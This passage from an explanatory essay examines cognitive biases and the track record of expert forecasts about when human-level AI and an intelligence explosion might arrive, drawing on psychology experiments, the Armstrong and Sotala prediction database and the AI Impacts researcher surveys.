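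Yudkowsky made a more specific claim in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He argued that people place the "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence because they spend their lives comparing people with each other. On a scale that also includes mice, chimpanzees and all possible machines, the two would be almost at the same point. An AI might spend years below the human range, where few people pay attention to its progress, and then go from dull to brilliant very quickly.

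An invented scale shows how this would affect a forecast. On it, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 60, a dull person 95 and Einstein 100, and AI gains 5 points a year. AI takes ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee, seven more to match the dull person, and one more to match Einstein. A forecaster who wrongly puts the dull person at 50 will expect that last stage to take ten years. Since AI improves at a steady rate throughout, the forecaster is surprised only because of the misplaced score.

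The time machines take to cross the human range has varied enormously. A chess program called Mac Hack entered human tournaments in 1967 and played like a modest club player. It took another thirty years for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and that long gap does not fit Yudkowsky's prediction well. Results on a simulated bar exam for American lawyers fit it much better. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 percent of test takers, while GPT-3.5, released only months earlier, had scored in around the bottom 10 percent. A later reanalysis by the researcher Eric Martínez put GPT-4 considerably lower, but the jump was still large.

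This variety is one reason to doubt that there is a single scale of intelligence. The writer Kevin Kelly, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), argued that intelligence consists of many abilities, so it makes little sense to call one mind simply higher than another. A pocket calculator is far better than Einstein at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Intelligence tests do not provide such a scale either. An IQ score shows how a person ranks among other people, and test makers space the scores to form a bell curve. A gap of 30 points is therefore not an amount of intelligence and cannot be compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee.

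Without an independent scale to check people's impressions against, nobody can show that they exaggerate the distance between a dull and a brilliant person. Yudkowsky could make his claim testable by restating it for particular skills. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant skill is AI research, and the question is how long machines will take to get from a weak researcher's level to the best researcher's.

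Chalmers had already noted that the argument for an explosion does not require a general scale of intelligence. It requires only an ability that helps a system build another system with more of that ability, and other important abilities that improve with it. Kelly's objection therefore counts against Yudkowsky's picture of the scale more than against the possibility of runaway feedback.

### Chains of events and alternative routes

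Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. One bet paid out if a player drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if the player drew red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag that was 90 percent red. Most people preferred the seven draws, even though the chance of winning was 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent, compared with 50 percent for the single draw.

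Another bet paid out if the player drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was only 10 percent red. The chance of drawing no red is again 0.9⁷, so the chance of drawing at least one is 52 percent. Most people preferred the single draw at 50 percent. Tversky and Kahneman explained both choices by anchoring. People start from the 90 percent or the 10 percent and adjust too little, so they overrate the chance of an event that needs every step to succeed and underrate the chance of one that can happen in several ways.

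In each case the people who chose wrongly gave up only two percentage points. Their choices show the direction of the error but not its size, because choosing between two bets does not reveal the probability a person has in mind.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the finding explained some mistakes outside the laboratory. Developing a new product usually requires many things to go right, so people are too confident that it will succeed. A nuclear reactor can fail if any essential part does, so people underestimate the risk. An intelligence explosion can resemble either case. Muehlhauser and Salamon treat it as an event that can happen in several ways, because people might build a machine of human-level intelligence by writing it from scratch, copying a brain or using some other method. If they are right, most people underestimate its probability.

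Critics see an intelligence explosion as a chain of events. Human-level AI has to arrive, it has to be good at AI research, each gain has to lead to another of sufficient size, and nothing can interrupt the process. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took this approach to a related forecast, about AI that can do almost all human work cheaply. They assigned probabilities to ten necessary conditions, ranging from better algorithms to the absence of a war over Taiwan, and multiplied them to get 0.4 percent.

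Such a product depends heavily on the probability given to each step. Ten steps at 58 percent each give about 0.4 percent, ten at 80 percent give 11 percent, and ten at 90 percent give 35 percent. Yudkowsky calls reaching a tiny probability this way the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely, and overlook ways around a step. If he is right, forecasters who multiply step by step may arrive at too low a figure, whereas Bar-Hillel's bettors, who judged a chain as a whole, overestimated its probability.

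Whether a forecast looks like a chain of events or a set of alternatives depends partly on how the forecaster frames the problem. Suppose one route to an intelligence explosion has four steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, and there are two other routes just like it.

| How the forecaster builds the estimate | Probability of an explosion |
|---|---|
| Counts only one route | 24% |
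| Counts three fully independent routes | 56% |
| Counts three routes that share their first two steps | 43% |

In the last row, the shared steps might be that chips keep getting cheaper and that governments do not halt the research. The chance that both succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that at least one of the three routes then gets through its remaining two steps is 1 − (1 − 0.49)³, or about 0.87. Multiplying 0.49 by 0.87 gives 0.43. Each estimate follows correctly from its assumed structure. Muehlhauser and Salamon and their critics disagree about which structure is right, and the bias that Bar-Hillel found cannot settle that question.

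Listing the alternatives can also cause errors. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a person who had died in the United States had died of natural causes. The average estimate was 58 percent. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73 percent. The true figure was over 90 percent, so the list made people more accurate. But for unnatural causes, whose true share was about 8 percent, a similar list raised the total from 32 to 53 percent. A reader who sees six routes to an intelligence explosion listed may likewise judge one more likely, whether or not the higher estimate is justified.

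These experiments used marbles and causes of death, where the true probabilities are known. Nobody knows the true probabilities for an intelligence explosion, so a critic who suspects either error has to examine the structure of the individual forecast. The critic can check whether all its steps are necessary, whether its routes are separate, and whether each probability takes account of the steps before it.

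### Detailed stories

Adding a detail to a prediction can make it more convincing but never more probable, because every detail is one more thing that has to be true. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda to 142 students and asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

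Tversky and Kahneman also found the error among professional forecasters. At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, they asked 115 participants, most of them professional analysts, for probability estimates about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. Both groups gave low probabilities, but the estimates were about three times as high when the invasion was included. The invasion gave people a reason to expect the break, which made the longer story easier to believe even though it covered fewer possible futures.

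Some psychologists do not accept that such answers are errors of reasoning. Some participants may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, or take "probable" to mean plausible. When experimenters ask how many of a hundred women like Linda fit each description, far fewer people break the rule. The conference result is harder to explain this way, because each analyst saw only one version. But that also means no individual analyst gave inconsistent answers. The analysts who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland.

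Hanson raises a similar suspicion when he compares a sudden AI takeover to a comic-book plot. A single inventor makes one discovery in a basement and soon controls the world, and the story has a hero, a secret and a dramatic ending. If people find the forecast believable because of these features, its popularity is poor evidence that it is true, but the comparison does not show that it is false. Stories about space travel were common long before the Moon landings, and the quality of their plots was no guide to whether the rockets would work.

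*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed well-known story about an intelligence explosion. It follows a fictional company almost month by month as its AI systems take over its research, and has one ending in which companies continue to race and another in which they slow down. *AI 2027* compares the exercise to the war games that armed forces use to study a possible conflict over Taiwan. It argues that working through a whole sequence of events exposes questions that a general forecast would miss. A concrete prediction also lets others say where they disagree and check later who was right, as Naam did when he compared the scenario with data from OpenAI.

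This defence reasonably justifies using a scenario as a tool for thinking, but it gives little information about the scenario's probability. If a story contains 20 independent details and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them come true is 12 percent. *AI 2027* contains many more than 20 details, so events will almost certainly not follow it exactly, and it did not claim otherwise. The probability of an intelligence explosion is higher than the probability of this exact scenario, because it covers every way in which one could happen, including many that nobody has written down.

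Readers may mistakenly transfer their belief in the story to the general claim. Some evidence suggests that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the US presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the outcome it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Neither outcome was hard to picture beforehand, so a detailed account of something as unfamiliar as an intelligence explosion might well have a larger effect.

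Researchers could test this by asking randomly chosen people for the probability of an explosion, half of them before reading *AI 2027* and half afterwards. Higher estimates after reading would not by themselves prove a bias, because readers may learn something from the scenario's arguments and information. A fairer comparison would give one group the story and another group the same arguments without the story. It would also help to include a story of similar length in which progress stalls, since a vivid account of exhausted data, failed investments and disappointed customers might lower people's estimates just as easily.

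### Plans and dates

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has taken longer. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days but took 55, and about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Even their estimates of how long they would need if everything went as badly as possible were too short, averaging 49 days.

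To find the cause, Buehler and colleagues then asked people to think aloud while predicting. Most of what people said was about how they would carry out the task, and they seldom mentioned earlier tasks. People who did remember a late project tended to blame a special circumstance, such as a broken computer, that they did not expect to happen again. Just asking people to recall earlier deadlines did little to reduce their optimism. The optimism disappeared when the researchers had people work out a prediction consistent with their past experience, which amounts to making them take the outside view.

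The same bias would make AI developers' own forecasts too early. A laboratory's research director can list in detail the planned steps from today's models to an automated researcher, but not the obstacles that nobody has met yet. If the director's estimate were off by the same factor as the students', about 1.6, a project planned for three years would take almost five. That factor comes from undergraduates writing theses, so the calculation gives only a rough sense of the error's size.

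Evidence from large projects suggests that experience and money do not solve the problem. According to *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 projects, including dams, railways and computer systems, kept to both budget and schedule. The people in charge often had a reason to overpromise, because a more honest plan might not have won approval.

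AI companies have similar reasons to announce early dates, which makes the planning fallacy hard to identify in their forecasts. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but this did not happen. He might have committed the planning fallacy, tried to attract customers and investors, or made a reasonable guess about a problem that turned out to be unusually hard. Schedules that engineers wrote for their own use would help distinguish these explanations, since the engineers had less reason to exaggerate in them.

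The planning fallacy also applies much less to people who are not doing the work. Buehler and colleagues asked observers to predict when someone else would finish a task, and they tended to predict a later time than the real one. Independent forecasters therefore have no general tendency to name dates that are too early, and might even name dates that are too late. But forecasters who take their dates from developers can repeat the developers' optimism even if they have none of their own.

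AI research plans also differ from plans for student theses because AI tools may speed up the work during the project, so that later steps take less time than they would have at the start. A developer can forecast too late a date by ignoring this speedup, or too early a date by overestimating it.

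## The record of expert forecasts and of past AI predictions

Exponential growth bias makes forecasts too cautious, while the planning fallacy makes them too optimistic. Laboratory experiments cannot show which error is larger when experts make real forecasts, so records of those forecasts are more useful. Nobody can score a forecast of an intelligence explosion yet, but researchers have scored tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and the economy. They have also collected predictions published since the 1950s of when human-level AI would arrive.

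### Political experts

For nearly 20 years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people whose work involved forecasting, such as economists, political scientists and journalists, to predict political and economic events. By 2003, he had collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the number of predictions as about 28,000, probably because it counts the three probabilities an expert gave for each question as one prediction.

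*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes the method. Tetlock might ask an expert whether economic growth would be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or higher. The expert would divide ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed. Tetlock then scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is high when a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that do not.

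The experts were barely more accurate than a forecaster who gave every outcome a one-third chance. Simple rules that assumed the recent past would continue did slightly better than the experts, and statistical models did far better. Berkeley undergraduates did much worse than the experts, so some knowledge clearly helped. But neither years of experience nor working in the relevant field made an expert more accurate, and specialist knowledge increased confidence more than accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock think an attentive reader of a good news magazine already has most of the knowledge that helps.

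The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had made the experts look worse than they were. The questions were hard, and the three outcomes were all plausible, so the experts got no credit for ruling out absurd ones, such as an economy growing by a million percent. This is a fair criticism of the comparison with the chimpanzee, but it does not explain why the experts were less accurate than simple rules applied to the same questions.

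Accuracy depended more on how experts thought than on what they knew. Tetlock called people who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and people who combined many ideas and often doubted them "foxes". Foxes were more accurate than random guessing and occasionally more accurate than the simple rules, while hedgehogs were less accurate than both. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59 percent of the amount Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change and did especially badly on long-range questions, according to CXO Advisory's summary of the book.

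These findings give the biased-forecaster argument some support. An intelligence explosion is one big idea that can be used to predict the future of jobs, wars and science, and it implies enormous change. However, someone who dismisses every advance in AI as hype is also relying on one big idea. The success of simple rules is also hard to apply, because "more of the same" could mean that the world economy keeps growing by a few percent a year or that AI systems keep improving as fast as they have recently. These two rules give very different forecasts over ten years.

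In one of Tetlock's experiments, foxes overrated detailed scenarios more than other experts did. He asked some experts whether Canada would break up, then had them give probabilities for a larger number of detailed scenarios, which combined election results, referendums and economic downturns. Each expert's probabilities should have added up to 1, but the sum averaged 1.58 across all the experts and 2.09 among foxes. People who are good at imagining how things might happen seem especially likely to overrate detailed stories, so open-minded readers of *AI 2027* may need to be more careful than stubborn ones.

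Some of Tetlock's hedgehogs defended themselves by saying that the questions covered too short a period and that long-term trends would prove them right. People who forecast an intelligence explosion and people who expect AI to disappoint can both say the same. But different hedgehogs believed in many incompatible trends, so most of them would have been wrong in the long term too.

### Bias, noise and missing information

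According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), US intelligence agencies set up forecasting tournaments after their embarrassing claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in these tournaments. Training, teamwork and grouping the most accurate forecasters together all improved the project's forecasts. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used the tournament data to find out why these methods worked.

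Satopää and colleagues divide forecasting error into three parts. Bias makes forecasts consistently too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when a forecaster reacts to irrelevant news. The rest of the error comes from missing information. They illustrate these with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The Brier scores in the table follow from this example.

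| Forecaster | Forecast for two heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance (bias) | always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50%, at random | 0.250 |

Averaging forecasts reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. For example, a thousand people might forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads, which has a 25 percent chance. If each person mistakes a different unrelated toss for the first one, their average forecast will be close to 25 percent, and averaging will improve the expected Brier score from 0.250 to about 0.188 (lower is better). If they all think heads has a 60 percent chance, their average will still be 36 percent. *Decomposing the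 Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* found that simple averaging improved real forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. A large survey of AI researchers can therefore give a stable average date that is badly wrong if the researchers share a bias.

All three of the project's methods reduced noise, but only teamwork reduced bias, according to INSEAD Knowledge, the magazine of Ville Satopää's business school. In a passage quoted by Commoncog, the research team attributed, as a rule of thumb, about half of the gain in accuracy to less noise, a quarter to less bias and a quarter to more information. Even the training, which the project designed to correct biases, worked almost entirely by reducing noise.

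Much of what looks like bias in human forecasts may therefore be noise. This weakens both sides' use of the psychology experiments, because a bad date for human-level AI may reflect a random error rather than a predictable one. Satopää and colleagues add that separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event is "difficult, arguably impossible". They needed forecasts of many events to do it, and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event.

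Bias may matter more in forecasts that look further ahead. In slides about the tournament, INSEAD (2023) reports that bias mattered more when the event was distant and information mattered more as it approached. The forecasts it analyzed were made at most 60 days before the event, so applying the pattern to forecasts made decades ahead is speculative.

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a more recent test, in which teams of social scientists predicted trends such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias month by month for a year. In the first tournament 86 teams made 359 forecasts, and in a second, six months later, 120 teams made 546 after seeing new data. On average, the scientists did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

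This comparison is slightly unfair to the scientists, since combining the public's forecasts removed much of their noise. Teams did better when they had published on the topic, included several disciplines, used simple models and relied on earlier data. Unlike in Tetlock's study, knowledge of the subject did help. The COVID-19 pandemic also made that year unusually hard to predict.

### Technology forecasts

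Forecasts about science and technology are sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports 773 expert forecasts of whether repeats of five laboratory studies would confirm the original results, and none of the repeats did. The experts' average Brier score was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 percent every time. They did worst at predicting whether a repeat would find a statistically significant effect, where they scored 0.55, the same as a forecaster who gave every repeat a 74 percent chance of success.

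These experts were too optimistic about work in their own field. But they forecast only five studies, all with the same outcome, so a forecaster who is well calibrated over a hundred studies might still have done badly on these. Predicting whether an existing result will hold up is also different from predicting when an invention will arrive.

Energy forecasters have made the opposite mistake. For many years, most of them greatly overestimated the future cost of solar power. This error resembles exponential growth bias, but the forecasters may also have failed to foresee how much governments would subsidise solar panels.

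*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, separates progress by "grind", which needs a lot of money and ordinary hard work, from progress by insight, which needs a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable because the efforts of many engineers average out, as they did in Moore's law. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, even though they know exactly what the proof has to show, and someone forecasting AI may not even know which insights are missing.

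In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010, and that strong AI would follow around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imagined dialogue that Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had good data only on the first of these.

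Yudkowsky, whose own forecast of a singularity by 2021 had just failed, also points out that some people predicted powered flight and nuclear weapons decades too early. Others said they were fifty years away only two years before they arrived.

### Conditions for expertise

Armstrong and Sotala summarise research by the psychologists James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on when expert judgement is reliable. Experts do well when similar cases recur, the underlying patterns stay the same, and they quickly learn whether they were right. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts or analyse it objectively. They do badly on unique problems whose circumstances keep changing.

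Weather forecasters have most of these advantages. Gardner and Tetlock describe them, along with professional bridge players, as among the best-calibrated professionals ever studied. A forecaster who gives a chance of rain every day can check 365 predictions a year, and the physics of clouds does not change. Even so, their forecasts are accurate for only a few days ahead.

Someone who expects human-level AI in twenty years has to wait twenty years to find out whether they were right, and any forecasts they make in the meantime concern the same event. The field may also change completely before then, as AI did when researchers moved from hand-written rules to neural networks. The only clear point Armstrong and Sotala found in such forecasters' favour is that people expect their predictions to contain errors.

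Technical skill does not remove this difficulty. An engineer who has trained hundreds of neural networks has had quick feedback on which methods work and can probably predict well whether a small change will improve the next network, but has never seen human-level AI arrive.

Forecasters can do better by breaking the problem into parts, building models, or making short-term predictions that they can check. Armstrong and Sotala found that some published forecasts did this, but surprisingly many did not. Checking short-term predictions has become more practical since 2021, because many forecasts of particular AI abilities have come due. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

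### Early predictions of human-level AI

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made the best-known failed prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* (dmccreary) gives the usual date of 1965, when the sentence appeared in a book by Simon. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) dates it to 1960, but Simon was wrong by decades on either date.

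Muehlhauser read the original texts and thinks people exaggerate Simon's prediction. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he meant machines with fully human intelligence. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. The passage therefore moderates Simon's forecast about employment but hardly changes his claim about what machines would be able to do. In 1957 Simon had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

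The central date in I. J. Good's forecasts moved some 15 years later in little more than a decade. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989. He expected an explosion to follow once such a machine could design a better one. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

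At least one famous prediction may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained careless mistakes such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

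These men did not speak for everyone in the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that predictions tend to be "far too conservative" because people extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially. Kurzweil popularized this underestimation argument decades later. Yet Shannon correctly doubted that simulated networks of neurons would produce spectacular results within the next decade or two.

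### The Armstrong and Sotala database

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger collection of predictions in place of the famous anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), which Yudkowsky had co-founded, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. 95 of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, for instance by taking the middle of a range.

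Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and dates so far apart cannot all rest on sound expertise. The dates also clustered, with 34 of the 95 falling 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters might favor this range because it is close enough to make their work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers.

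They found no support for another popular explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* later found almost no correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI (r = −0.017).

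The most quoted finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was based on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, depending on how they had justified each prediction.

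Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but maintained that experts are poor at predicting when AI will be developed, because their predictions conflict, many have already failed, and experts lack the conditions in which expertise develops. These reasons hold despite the error. They support the conclusion that experts are unreliable, but not the stronger claim that experts know no more than anyone else.

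Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. The share of predicted dates that were 10 to 25 years ahead ranged from 13 percent among people outside the field to 54 percent among researchers working specifically on general AI, who tend to give early dates. It was 27 percent among other AI researchers. Some groups were very small, so the percentages are rough, but they don't suggest that everyone was guessing in the same way.

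### Failed predictions and constant distances

Armstrong and Sotala also compared the 15 predictions that had already failed with the rest. They found the two sets much alike and concluded that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* found a flaw in this reasoning.

Suppose in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. By 2011, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, as have the 10- and 20-year predictions from 1990 and the 10-year prediction from 2000. Half of the failures are 10-year predictions, although these make up only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines on average than the rest, even if forecasters never change their habits. If the timelines are equally long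 on average, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones.

AI Impacts corrected the database by removing duplicates and surveys and adding some missing predictions, which reduced the total from 95 to 65. It then found similar waiting times in predictions from before and after 2000. The six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six had waiting times below the full set's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

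A forecaster can keep predicting human-level AI "in about twenty years" without ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks it has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year will put the median date 20 years ahead. If ten years pass without human-level AI or any relevant news, the median will still be 20 years ahead. A constant waiting time is suspicious only when news about AI should have changed it, and AI research produced plenty of news between 1960 and 2012.

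### What the record can show now

The failures of early AI predictions count heavily against the methods behind them. Simon and Good had seen programs prove theorems and play simple games, and they assumed that the remaining problems would be solved about as quickly. Anyone who now predicts a date for human-level AI from impressive test results should explain why that inference is more reliable this time.

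It is much less clear how typical the published predictions were. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The collectors had ties to the futurists and would have easily found their predictions. The collection contains only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, perhaps because researchers who thought human-level AI was a long way off saw no reason to publish a date. AI Impacts estimates that public statements give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

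A record of this kind also shows errors in only one direction, because until human-level AI arrives, only predictions that were too early can be proved wrong. In 1902, every predicted date for powered flight that had already passed was wrong, and the Wright brothers flew the following year. The list of failed predictions would have looked much the same if flight had still been a hundred years away.

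Some of the database's open predictions have now come due. In 2011 the futurist J. Storrs Hall predicted that AI would be replacing scientists and other thinkers within a decade, but by 2021 it was not. Half of the dates in the database fall in or before 2030. Shane Legg, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, told Kruel in 2011 that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date when a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer has to convince judges that it is human.

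The cluster of predictions that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years now looks less like a sign of bias than it once did. Such a prediction made in 2012 refers to 2027 to 2037. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. This agreement does not prove the older forecasts right, since today's estimates could also be wrong.

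Even an accurate date would be weak evidence of skill. If human-level AI arrives in 2033, a prediction of "in about twenty years" will have been right to within a year or so if made in 2012, but about twenty years too early if made in 1992, though the same habit might have produced both. To tell skill from luck, a critic would need to see the forecaster's reasoning or a series of shorter-term predictions that the same person got right.

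The record also gives little support to confident doubters. Progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should attach much more uncertainty to any date. This conclusion best fits errors in both directions, and following it means giving some probability to early dates as well as late ones.

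The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did better than the early optimists by examining their methods. In 1965 he argued that the AI programs of the time could not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be poor but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was criticising programs that followed explicit rules written by people. Modern language models learn from examples, so a sceptic today needs a new argument about how they work and where they will stop improving.

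## Surveys of AI researchers: wording and selection

Most of the dates in the Armstrong and Sotala database came from people who had chosen to publish one. Survey designers put the same question to everyone in a selected group, including people who would never have volunteered a date. They can also test for framing effects by giving different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the group.

### Two ways of asking for a date

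The research group AI Impacts has run the largest series of these surveys. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it questioned researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which had 738 and 2,778 respondents. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, not when anyone would use it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The surveys defined it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

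Half of the respondents gave the probability that the milestone would arrive within fixed numbers of years, for example 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023 the first group put the 50 percent point 34 years ahead and the second group put it 17 years ahead, although someone with settled beliefs would describe the same curve either way.

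The difference is just as large when converted into probabilities. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a 50 percent chance of arrival within 17 years would imply about 4 percent a year, and a 50 percent chance within 34 years about 2 percent. The chance of arrival within ten years would then be about 33 percent on one wording and 18 percent on the other.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found the same effect in forecasts from 296 researchers surveyed in 2019. Questions with fixed probabilities produced timelines 57 percent shorter than questions with fixed years. In an analysis of wording together with demographic characteristics, only wording significantly predicted the date a person gave. The effect had the same direction in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample.

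Neither team established the cause. Asking for the year when the chance reaches 90 percent may lead people to assume the event will happen, whereas asking for the chance within ten years lets them answer "1 percent". The numbers in the question could also act as anchors, as the numbers on the wheel of fortune did.

### Every task and every job

AI Impacts also asked about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In every round, the forecast date for this has been more than fifty years later than the date for machines outperforming people at every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do the second should also be able to do the first, and the date for jobs should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives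 the results of the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026 from answers collected in December 2024.

| Answers from | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for jobs moved 28 years later. A writer could therefore have presented researchers as becoming either more or less confident by choosing which question to cite.

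Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Before the question about all jobs, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest case may have made their forecasts later, much as listing causes of death changed people's estimates in Tversky and Koehler's experiment. Respondents also may not think of a job as a collection of tasks.

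In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the question about tasks and 774 to the question about jobs. Nobody answered both, so the 69-year gap between the answers doesn't mean that any individual contradicted themselves. But because the groups were large and randomly assigned, differences between the people in them are unlikely to explain the gap.

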